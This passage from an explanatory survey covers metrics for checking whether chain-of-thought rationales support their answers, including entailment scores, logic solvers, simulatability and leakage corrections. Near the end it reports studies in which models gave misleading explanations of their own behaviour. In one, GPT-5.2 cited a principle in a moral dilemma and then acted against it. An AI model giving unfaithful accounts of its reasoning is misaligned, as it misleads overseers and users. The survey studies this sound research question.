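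The intra-step score also doesn't check whether a step's premises are true. In a logic puzzle that You and colleagues constructed, a rationale contains the step "I use rule (AZ -> SG) to derive SG", although the puzzle has no such rule. The intra-step score was still a perfect 1.00, because SG follows from the rule as the step states it.

### What goes wrong with ordinary NLI models

The pens problem shows why neither standard is safe. Here the premise is the whole source and the probabilities are invented.

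| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | 1 − contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pens are often blue" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "She has 7 pens left" | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "She has 8 pens left" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all three claims pass on the contradiction-only score and fail on the entailment score. The contradiction-only score is also higher for the irrelevant claim from variant B than for the correct claim.

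An NLI model can reasonably label the correct claim neutral, because the claim depends on two unstated premises, that Mia has no other pens and that giving pens away leaves her with fewer. People assume these without noticing, but an NLI model may not. To label "She has 7 pens left" correctly, the model also has to compute 3 × 4 − 5, and training on photo captions gives it little practice in arithmetic.

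Checks that compare one pair of statements at a time can also miss contradictions that only appear when three or more statements are combined. For example, any two of the statements "Mia has 3 boxes", "Each box holds 4 pens" and "The boxes hold 8 pens in all" can be true together, but all three can't, so even a perfect NLI model would find no contradiction in any pair. You et al. give this as the reason ROSCOE's and ReCEval's scores missed the more complex errors in their tests.

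Joining all the earlier statements into one long premise avoids that problem but creates others. The model has to find the two or three relevant sentences among many irrelevant ones, and the premise may be much longer than any in its training data.

### Prompting a language model to check

Early attempts to replace the NLI model with a general language model gave poor results, even though such a model can do arithmetic, read long texts and supply common knowledge. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, could tell if whole rationales were correct, using 50 valid rationales and 50 with mistakes for each of six datasets. On grade-school maths, ChatGPT called nearly all of them correct, so it judged 98% of the valid rationales correctly but only 4% of the faulty ones, an accuracy of 51%. Adding two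 worked examples to the prompt helped on only one dataset, which contained questions about dates, where accuracy rose to 63%.

One of their faulty rationales shows that a checker has to notice wrong steps even when the final answer is right. The question asks how much more likely you are to roll above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct calculation is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The model wrote 1/3 for the first probability and 1/12 for the second. Both are wrong, but it subtracted them correctly and got the right answer, since 1/3 − 1/12 is also 1/4.

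Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant context was distracting the checker, so they had models write rationales in a format they named Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question, then writes each step with the numbers of the statements it uses. In the pens problem, suppose fact 2 is that Mia gives away 5 and step 4 is "3 boxes of 4 make 12". The next step would read "(by 2, 4) 12 minus 5 is 7", and the checker would receive only that step and statements 2 and 4. A rationale is valid only if every step passes. The checker may use common knowledge, so a step can rely on November having 30 days even if that isn't among the premises.

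Ling and colleagues report that most of the reasoning that passed this check was rigorous, and that much of the reasoning that failed was imprecise even when the answer was right. *SymStep* (2026) objects that the same model makes and verifies each claim, so an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge can survive the check.

### Selecting the premises

Natural Program works only on rationales written in its own format. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) start from an ordinary rationale and then use a language model to find each step's premises. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier statements that is enough to verify the step, but would not be if any statement were removed.

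Missing a premise does more harm than including an unnecessary one, because it can make a sound step look unsupported. Recall, the share of needed premises that the model finds, therefore matters more than precision, the share of the premises it picks that are needed. GPT-4o had 94% recall and 86% precision on grade-school maths, and 90% recall and 69% precision on competition problems.

Those figures come from asking a model for all of a step's premises at once. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each earlier step separately. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, this raised GPT-4o's recall from 94% to 99% but cut its precision from 89% to 75%, because the model began to include the premises of a step's premises.

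A model first checks each step alone for arithmetic errors, then checks it for logical errors using only the selected premises. A program then follows the links between steps and marks every step that is valid in itself but depends on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. If variant A had ended with the answer 8, that last step would be an accumulation error, because 8 follows from the faulty step "12 minus 5 is 8".

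They compared this procedure with a single prompt that showed the model everything up to the step and asked for a verdict. These are the accuracies, in percent, on grade-school solutions with wrong answers:

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, selected premises | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, selected premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
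| Contains an error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Inherits an error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

Both models improved most on inherited errors. Some of that gain must come from the program that follows the links, because the single prompt left the tracing to the model. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter context.

Accuracy on sound reasoning fell more for smaller models. On grade-school solutions with right answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 65%. On competition maths, its overall accuracy also fell, from 60% to 55%, while GPT-4o's rose from 67% to 76%.

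The labels in this experiment came mostly from another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. The experiment also included correct solutions in which GPT-4o had planted errors and adjusted the later steps to match. The planted errors were still easier to find than natural ones. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87% for solutions with planted errors and 65% for solutions with natural errors. EntailmentBank results like ReCEval's 0.89 also come from planted errors, so they may overstate how well a metric finds natural ones.

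Premise selection is still used with newer models. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing reasoning errors, prompts GPT-5 to pick the earlier steps on which each step directly relies, counting the question itself as step 0. The links can show whether a step supports the answer, which a pass or fail for each step can't. In variant B, the answer 7 would link directly to the question and nothing would link to the rationale's only step, "Pens are often blue", which would show that the step doesn't support the answer.

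### Errors inherited from earlier steps

A checker that assumes all earlier steps are true will accept any step that follows from an earlier mistake. A checker that uses only the source avoids this, but it has to verify a late step in a long derivation without the intermediate steps. ARES, a method by You et al., is designed to avoid both problems by weighting each earlier claim according to how well it was itself supported.

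ARES assigns each statement of the source a probability of being sound, usually 1. It then goes through the rationale in order. An entailment model, which can be a prompted language model, estimates how probable it is that the claims kept so far entail the next one, and ARES keeps the new claim with exactly that probability. A claim's score is its average entailment probability over all the sets of earlier claims that might have survived:

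τₖ = Σ_α E(C(α), cₖ) × Pr(α)

Here cₖ is the claim, α is one choice of which earlier claims to keep, C(α) is the set of claims kept, and E is the entailment model's estimate.

Suppose again that variant A ends with "The answer is 8". Let the entailment model give "12 minus 5 is 8" a probability of 0.1, and give the final answer 0.98 if that step is among the premises and 0.05 if it isn't. The answer's score is then

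τ = 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14

while a checker that took every earlier step as true would give it 0.98.

The sum has a term for every subset of the earlier claims, so its size doubles with each step. ARES estimates it by random sampling instead. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the average of N samples misses the true value by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). For m steps, the probability that any estimate is off by more than ε is at most m times that. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure rate δ gives

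N = log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

Checking ten steps with an error of 0.1 and a failure rate of 10% requires 265 samples per step. In practice, using only 17 samples barely changed the results on three of the four datasets and lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.60 on the fourth.

This is the statistical guarantee in the paper's title, and it covers only sampling error. If the entailment model is confidently wrong about a step, ARES's estimate will be wrong even when the sampling error is small.

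Weiqiu You and colleagues compared ARES with other methods on four datasets. PRMBench contains mathematical solutions with modified steps, and DeltaBench contains long reasoning by models. They built the other two to study inherited errors. ClaimTrees consists of abstract logic puzzles, and CaptainCookRecipes is about the order of steps in cooking. In both, they removed a rule or an ingredient that the rationale needs, so they knew exactly which later steps became unsound. The table gives the macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over sound and unsound steps. All figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

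| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Entailment from all earlier claims | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Entailment from the source only | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| ROSCOE Self-Consistency | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| ROSCOE Source-Consistency | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| ReCEval intra-step | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
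| ReCEval inter-step | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| One prompt for the whole rationale | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

A method that gives every step the same verdict scores about 0.34 when sound and unsound steps are equally common. ReCEval's intra-step score did this on ClaimTrees, where every step cites a rule and infers something from it, whether or not the rule exists.

ARES led by a wide margin on ClaimTrees, where it stayed at 0.89 or above for rationales of up to 50 steps while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On the two datasets that its designers didn't build, ARES had little or no advantage over the best simpler method. You et al. explain that inherited errors are rarer in natural rationales and that annotators don't always mark them. On PRMBench, the single prompt matched ARES, and with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it beat ARES by 0.68 to 0.64. Qwen3-4B also tended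 to label every next claim as entailed, which reduced ARES to 0.50 on DeltaBench.

Inherited errors matter most when a solution is judged only by its conclusion. In another test, each method had to choose between a correct PRMBench solution and its modified copy. Using only the last step's score, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time and the method that trusts all earlier claims 24%. The second figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because that method often gave both final steps the same score. When scores were averaged over all steps, the method that trusts earlier claims chose correctly 79% of the time and ARES 73%.

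### Translating steps into logic

NLI models and prompted models estimate entailment, but a logic solver can decide it exactly if someone first translates the text into formulas. To test whether a set of formulas F entails a claim c, the solver searches for a way to make every formula in F true and c false. If there is none, F entails c.

The pens problem becomes three formulas:

pens = 3 × 4
given = 5
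left = pens − given

The formulas can't all be true if left ≠ 7, so they entail left = 7 and contradict left = 8, the claim in variant A. Changing that one digit hardly moved ROSCOE's alignment scores, but here it changes the result from entailed to contradicted. However, the third formula isn't in the source. Without it, "left" could be any number, and the solver could neither prove nor refute left = 7.

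*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) automates this procedure, including the search for the missing formula. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language with terms for "all" and "some", and a solver compares the result with the formulas established so far. The step passes if it follows from those formulas and fails if it contradicts them. If it does neither, the language model proposes premises from the source or from common sense, and the solver checks the step again using the premises that are consistent with those formulas. A step that still doesn't follow is labelled "ungrounded", and one that the model can't translate is labelled "untranslatable".

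In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005 and a step states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This step needs the unstated premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Feng and colleagues add that the step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, but strictly it would not, because an age of 14 satisfies both formulas. The solver would reject the false step as ungrounded, and it would need another premise setting a minimum age to show a contradiction. Even a correct solver returns the intended verdict only if the premises are complete.

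Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on rationales that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA). All figures are percentages.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales that passed | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Passed without added premises | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct answers among those that passed | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
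| Correct answers among all rationales | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

The second row shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves unstated. Rationales that pass are more likely to have the correct answer, though only by three points on the biomedical questions. Failing is weak evidence of an error. On SARA, 80.0% of all rationales had the correct answer but only 13.2% both had it and passed, so about two-thirds of all rationales failed despite having the correct answer. Some of these surely contained bad steps, but the experiment can't show how many because it measured success by the answers and had no labels for the steps.

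When Claude revised its rationales to address the problems VeriCoT flagged, the share that passed verification on the logic puzzles rose from 45% to 60%, but the share of correct answers fell from 76% to 74%.

Adding premises can also let a rationale pass when it doesn't support its answer. VeriCoT counts a rationale as valid if it can find a consistent set of premises that entails every step. For variant B, it could add the premise "Pens are often blue", which is reasonable common sense and entails the first step. It could then derive the answer 7 from the source and a premise about giving things away. Variant B would pass because VeriCoT had supplied the argument missing from the rationale. Feng and colleagues use a second model to judge the premises. On SARA, it rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable and 77% necessary for the step, but a premise can be both and still supply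 reasoning that the rationale lacks.

*VeriCoT* is part of a broader effort to recover unstated premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) studies enthymemes, which are arguments with a missing premise. Its system generates a series of intermediate premises before the logical test. This step made its entailment judgements more accurate on two datasets, but on one of them the system was still worse at recognising entailment than non-entailment.

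A newer experiment, *Prove What You Can* (2026), shows which steps are hard for a prover. Models label each step by the kind of inference it makes. The prover rejected 2.8% of steps that apply a single "if … then" rule, 21.5% of compound steps (several inferences at once), and 28.7% of steps that restate something in other words. In about a quarter of the rejected compound steps, the model's reasoning used a premise missing from its list of supports, compared with 4.2% of accepted compound steps. Some other rejected steps weren't claims about the puzzle, for example a remark that the source doesn't mention whether the lion likes the dog.

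Steps in that system can also inherit errors, because the prover accepts any step that follows from its cited supports, even if it has already rejected one of them. On FOLIO, the dataset with the most natural language, 12.8% of the accepted steps cited a rejected support.

Steps in human-written reasoning can also fail these checks. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) applies them to derivations that people wrote as reference solutions, and lists three possible causes of a failure: a bad inference, a premise that the writer forgot to cite, or a mismatch between the sentence and its formula. To separate the first two, it tests each failed step again with all the original premises. If the step now passes, the inference was sound and the list of premises was incomplete. There is no comparable test for the third cause, because the solver is not given the sentence. Feng and colleagues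 also concede that a proof about the formulas guarantees nothing about the text they came from.

One way to avoid translation is to have the model write the formulas itself. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trains models to give each step as a formula in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, with the rule it applies and fewer than five premises. The paper describes the result as faithful and transparent, but its prompt instructs the model to reason first in a separate passage of free text and then write the formal steps as a summary. Even if a machine certifies that the summary is a valid proof, the model may have reached its answer in some other way, as in variant C.

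### Checking during generation

Several recent systems check each step as the model writes it, so that errors don't spread. In *SAFE* (2026), which deals with questions that require combining several passages of evidence, a second language model judges each new step, diagnoses any problem and advises how to correct it, and the first model rewrites the step before continuing. *LogicTrack* (2026) requires each step to state its context and an explanation. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows from these by logic alone, a language model judges whether the explanation is well grounded, and later steps can use a conclusion only if it has been verified.

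LogicTrack also turns the verdicts into a reward that guides its search for the next step. Its finished rationales will therefore tend to score well on the same check, even if they contain bad steps that the check can't detect. Measuring their quality requires a different metric or a human reader.

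## Scoring how much a rationale helps predict the answer

A step can pass every entailment check without helping to reach the answer. "12 is an even number" is true of the 12 pens in the boxes, but it doesn't help work out how many Mia has left. Another family of metrics scores a rationale by how much it helps a reader predict the answer, since a rationale that supports the answer should make it easier to predict. The reader is usually a second language model, called the simulator.

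The simplest such score is simulatability, the gain in the simulator's accuracy:

simulatability = accuracy(input and rationale) − accuracy(input alone)

If the simulator predicts 60 of 100 answers from the problems alone and 85 with the rationales, simulatability is 0.25. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) have the simulator predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, because the rationale is meant to explain that answer. Rationale Quality (RQ), a similar score by Wiegreffe and colleagues, uses the correct answer instead.

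For a single rationale, the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever the simulator would have predicted the answer anyway. Pointwise V-information (PVI) is finer because it compares probabilities:

PVI = log₂ p(answer | input, rationale) − log₂ p(answer | input)

The unit is the bit, and each bit means that the probability of the answer has doubled. The average over a dataset is the conditional V-information:

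I_V(R → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

Here X is the input, R is the rationale and Y is the answer. V is a family of models, such as all the versions of one network that training could produce. H_V is the lowest average surprise, −log₂ p(answer), that any model in V can achieve.

The restriction to V is essential because ordinary information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could work out the 7 from Mia's problem and would learn nothing from any rationale. But "12 minus 5 is 7" helps a small model that is bad at subtraction predict the answer, so the score depends on the simulator as well as the rationale.

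### Information gain at each step

Besides its entailment checks, the ReCEval suite by Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) has a score for informativeness. It applies PVI to one step at a time, with the earlier steps in place of the input:

gain(i) = log₂ p(answer | steps 1 to i) − log₂ p(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

If we add up the gains of all N steps, each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends remain:

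Σᵢ gain(i) = log₂ p(answer | all N steps) − log₂ p(answer | no steps)

The gains thus divide the rationale's total effect among its steps. The rationale as a whole gets the lowest gain of any step. In this example the probabilities are invented:

| Step added | Probability of "7" afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.10 | |
| "3 boxes of 4 make 12" | 0.20 | log₂(0.20/0.10) = 1 bit |
| "12 is an even number" | 0.20 | log₂(0.20/0.20) = 0 bits |
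| "12 minus 5 is 7" | 0.80 | log₂(0.80/0.20) = 2 bits |

The total is 3 bits, but the useless step reduces the rationale's score to 0. In variant A, "12 minus 5 is 8" would probably lower the probability of 7 and so have a negative gain. But if the model had answered 8, the same false step would have a high gain, so information gain can't replace a check for correctness.

In practice, ReCEval gives its simulator only the two previous steps, because this worked slightly better than giving it all of them. For grade-school maths, the simulator has to predict the question followed by the answer, and ReCEval averages the log probability over all the tokens in both. If the question has 24 tokens and the answer has one, a gain of 2 bits on the answer adds only 2/25 = 0.08 bits to the average. The rest of the score depends on how well the steps predict the wording of the question.

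Prasad and colleagues tested the score on human-written chains from EntailmentBank, the collection of science proofs, and found a positive gain at every step in 72.7% of them. They then added an uninformative step to each chain. The share fell to 36.4% when the added step repeated another word for word, 35.3% when it paraphrased one, and 38.6% when it was true but irrelevant. Requiring a gain at every step would therefore reject 27% of the good chains and accept more than a third of the padded ones. Requiring a gain only over every two consecutive steps would accept 87.7% of the good chains, but also about 70% of the padded ones.

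Ranking chains by their lowest gain works better than a fixed cut-off at zero. These are the Somers' D values for telling the padded chains from the originals:

| Added step | ReCEval information gain | Best ROSCOE score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| True but irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

For irrelevant sentences, information gain ranked about 84% of pairs correctly, while ROSCOE ranked 77% correctly. ROSCOE's similarity scores are better at finding exact copies, but an irrelevant sentence doesn't have to resemble any other step.

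ReCEval normally trains its simulator on human-written chains, which many tasks lack. Prasad and colleagues found that a larger model, LLaMA-7B, did at least as well without this training, with values between 0.68 and 0.70 on the development set.

### Leakage

Suppose that after "3 boxes of 4 make 12" the model skips the subtraction and writes "The answer is 7". The probability of 7 might rise from 0.20 to 0.98, a gain of log₂(0.98/0.20) ≈ 2.3 bits. That is more than the 2 bits for "12 minus 5 is 7", even though "The answer is 7" gives no reason for the answer, a problem researchers call label leakage.

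Leakage is hard to remove because the last step of a sound argument usually contains the answer, as "12 minus 5 is 7" does. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human explanations in a commonsense dataset and about 97% in a dataset of entailment questions give away the answer, and they don't consider this a fault. A corrected metric should still give credit for the reasons in a rationale, but not for stating the answer.

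**Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS)** sorts the rationales into two groups. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone, without the input. LAS is the plain average of the two groups' simulatability:

LAS = ½ × (simulatability of leaking rationales + simulatability of non-leaking rationales)

If 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 0.30, while the other 10 lower it by 0.10, ordinary simulatability is 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.26, but LAS is (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10. With rationales from one system that Hase and colleagues tested, the simulator predicted 93.7% of answers correctly, yet the system's LAS was −15.8 points because the non-leaking rationales tended to lower the simulator's accuracy.

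LAS can be noisy because a few rationales can carry a lot of weight; in the example, ten determine half the score. LAS is undefined if every rationale leaks, and leaking can still raise the score within the leaking group.

Three of the researchers checked LAS by doing the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. Their scores for individual rationales had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the automatic scores. Crowd workers' ratings of the rationales showed no clear relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale alone revealed the answer.

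**REV** changes the baseline. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare the rationale r with a "vacuous" rationale b, which merely combines the question and answer into a statement:

REV = log p(answer | r, b) − log p(answer | b)

For the pens problem, b would be "Mia has 7 pens left". A rationale that only repeats this adds nothing to b and should score about 0. But if the simulator already gives the answer a probability of 0.98 from b alone, even a perfect rationale can add no more than log₂(1/0.98) ≈ 0.03 bits. A good rationale can therefore get a high REV score only when the simulator can't easily predict the answer from b.

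This condition held well enough in Chen and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions. REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters, whereas LAS and RQ reversed two of them. The sign of REV matched human judgments of whether the rationale supported the answer for 80% of 250 rationales written by GPT-3. LAS and RQ scored only 35% and 23% of these rationales as supporting the answer, and both gave more than half of them a 0, which leaves the question open.

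Chen and colleagues also found that rationales for right and wrong answers had similar REV scores. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA, a model from Google, answered 59%, but their rationales had average scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Both models usually gave reasons that fitted their answer, even when it was wrong.

**RORA** tries to make the simulator ignore the leaking words. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, do this in three stages:

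1. They train a very simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone and use feature attribution to find the words it relies on. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so those words are probably leaks.
2. Another model rewrites only those words, once for each possible answer. This produces versions in which the leaking words point to different answers while the rest of the rationale stays much the same.
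3. They train the simulator on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a rule that works equally well in each. Since the leaking words no longer indicate the right answer reliably, the simulator has to use the rest.

The score is then the usual gain in log probability over a simulator that sees only the question. Blanking out the leaking words would be simpler, but the grammar around a blank can reveal the missing word. For example, a blank between an auxiliary and a main verb is probably "not".

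### Do the repairs work?

Jiang and colleagues compared the metrics on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the human-written rationale states that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The researchers also scored three altered versions: the same facts followed by the answer, a restatement of the question and answer, and the answer alone. A good metric should give similar scores to the two versions that contain the facts, and much lower scores to the other two. The metrics use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

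| Metric | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-information, no repair | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA scored the facts above rationales that leaked the answer. Without a correction for this leakage, "The answer is True" scored more than five times as high as the facts. LAS was undefined when every rationale leaked the answer, and it scored a restatement of the answer above the facts. REV gave its highest score to the bare answer.

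On a multiple-choice dataset, REV did rank the versions correctly. Jiang and colleagues explain that REV's simulator receives only the rationale on this dataset, and that a sentence such as "Rio de Janeiro is known for disco" doesn't indicate which part is the answer. This creates another loophole. A rationale that merely restated the question scored 0.436, higher than any other REV score they report, presumably because the simulator could use the question to identify which part was the answer.

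RORA's scores for individual rationales had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but the scores are still a weak guide to any single rationale. They also depend on the strength of the penalty. If it is too strong, the simulator unlearns the useful content as well, and all scores fall towards zero.

RORA would be hard to apply to the pens problem because it needs a list of possible answers and would probably treat the 7 in "12 minus 5 is 7" as a leak. Replacing the 7 with another number would make the decisive step false.

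### What FRAME requires

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, set three requirements for metrics of this kind:

- The metric should give its highest score to a reference rationale, for which they use the model's answer itself.
- The score should change when the reference rationale's meaning changes, and stay the same when only its wording does.
- The score should not depend on how good the model is at the task.

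Chan and colleagues test only whether a metric measures consistency between rationale and answer, and they treat leakage as a separate matter. Their reference rationale is therefore the answer itself, which is as consistent with the answer as a rationale can be. This means that "7" should score higher than any argument for 7, which is odd after the discussion of leakage. RORA is designed to give the bare answer a low score, so it would fail the first requirement.

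They compared four simulators. The first is the model under test. The second and third are separate pretrained models, one trained further to predict the correct answers, as in RQ, and the other to predict the tested model's answers, much as in LAS. The fourth is also trained to predict the tested model's answers but starts from random weights. The results below are for CoS-E v1.0, a commonsense dataset, in percentage points of accuracy.

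| Simulator | Score of the bare answer (higher is better) | Change when its meaning changes (higher is better) | Gap between right and wrong answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −34.4 | 26.9 | 23.4 |
| Pretrained, learns correct answers | 17.9 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| Pretrained, learns the model's answers | 18.6 | 15.1 | 23.2 |
| Not pretrained, learns the model's answers | 23.8 | 26.2 | 5.4 |

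The simulator without pretraining did best overall on the first and third requirements across three datasets, and the one trained on correct answers did best overall on the second. Chan and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining already gives a simulator a lot of information about the task, which makes the rationale's own contribution hard to isolate.

They also ran a small test with five people as simulators. To imitate a lack of pretraining, they shifted every letter by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The bare answer then raised people's accuracy by 72 points, compared with 52 points in plain English.

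A simulator without pretraining may reason quite differently from the model it stands in for. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond consistency between rationale and answer, since even a perfect score gives little evidence of how the model reasoned.

### Predicting answers to changed inputs

Changing the question reduces the problem of leakage. In counterfactual simulatability, an observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, then predicts the model's answer to the changed question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, in which the observer predicts once without the rationale and once with it. A rationale that only states the original answer adds nothing, because the observer already has that answer.

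This test can also detect variant C, which no score based on the original text can. Suppose we give Mia 4 boxes but leave in the hint that the answer is 7. An observer who trusts the rationale predicts 4 × 4 − 5 = 11, but a model that copies the hint still answers 7, so the rationale has made the observer's prediction worse.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Most of the changed questions used another real profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

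normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An increase from 80% to 84% would score 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Using the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

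Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. But it swerved when the men and women changed places.

Explanations may help people less than they help models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used StrategyQA questions and older models such as GPT-4. Explanations raised a weaker observer model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The accuracy of 28 human participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some participants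 abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

The model observers were also a poor substitute for people, matching human yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Results varied with the type of change made to the question, so the researchers' choice of changes can make a metric look better or worse.

The encouraging results of Mayne and colleagues may not extend beyond simple classification. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where users arguably need explanations most. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B gave no benefit to the five observers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained these two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate.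 The trained models' confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour were often wrong.

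## How far the step scores agree with human judges

Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE against human judgements of 965 model-written rationales for questions from five datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and DROP contains questions about a paragraph that require counting, adding or sorting. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from a photo caption. Cosmos QA and SemEval contain commonsense questions about everyday stories. A language model with 175 billion parameters wrote the maths rationales, and GPT-3 wrote the others. Far better models have since replaced both, so the results show how well ROSCOE detects the mistakes of models from 2022 or earlier.

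Five expert annotators rated the rationales from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence. They also answered yes-or-no questions about errors. One question was whether the rationale lacked a necessary step. The others applied to each step and covered errors such as bad grammar, repetition and wrong arithmetic. The question about logic comes closest to support, because annotators judged whether a step contradicted an earlier statement or drew a conclusion without enough support.

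Golovneva and colleagues struggled to get accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even when paying more than $30 an hour. The experts needed about two and a half minutes per rationale, so one person would take about 40 hours to label the whole set once.

### Damaged rationales and real ones

ROSCOE did much better on deliberately damaged rationales than on errors that models made themselves. With the fine-tuned embeddings, its best reference-free score had a Somers' D between 0.79 and 1.00 on the six datasets of damaged rationales, but between 0.51 and 0.82 on the five human-labelled datasets. That means it ranked 89% to 100% of pairs correctly on the damaged rationales and 76% to 91% on the human-labelled datasets.

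The perfect 1.00 comes from an easy test. Golovneva and colleagues copied a step word for word in explanations from EQASC, a commonsense dataset, and the repetition scores gave every explanation with a copied step a value near 0. The steps in a sound EQASC explanation have little in common, so none looked like copies. In the other datasets, some sound rationales also get a low repetition score.

The agreement with human judges is less impressive than it looks because each reported result is a maximum. For each dataset, Golovneva and colleagues calculated D for every combination of a score and an error type, dropped the results that weren't statistically significant, and reported the highest one. With eleven scores and nine error types, there are up to 99 combinations, and about five of those would pass at the 5% significance level even if the scores were unrelated to the errors. Someone checking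 a new rationale also has to choose a score without knowing which error to look for.

The appendix of the ROSCOE paper shows which error produced each maximum. All the values below use the fine-tuned embeddings.

| Dataset | Rationales | Highest D | Error behind it | Rationales with that error | Highest D for logic errors | Rationales with logic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 210 | 0.82 | Redundancy | 25 | 0.29 | 20 |
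| GSM8K | 200 | 0.51 | Redundancy | 13 | 0.22 | 57 |
| e-SNLI | 151 | 0.53 | Logic | 17 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Cosmos QA | 195 | 0.59 | Redundancy | 15 | 0.30 | 48 |
| SemEval | 209 | 0.52 | Grammar | 6 | none significant | 17 |

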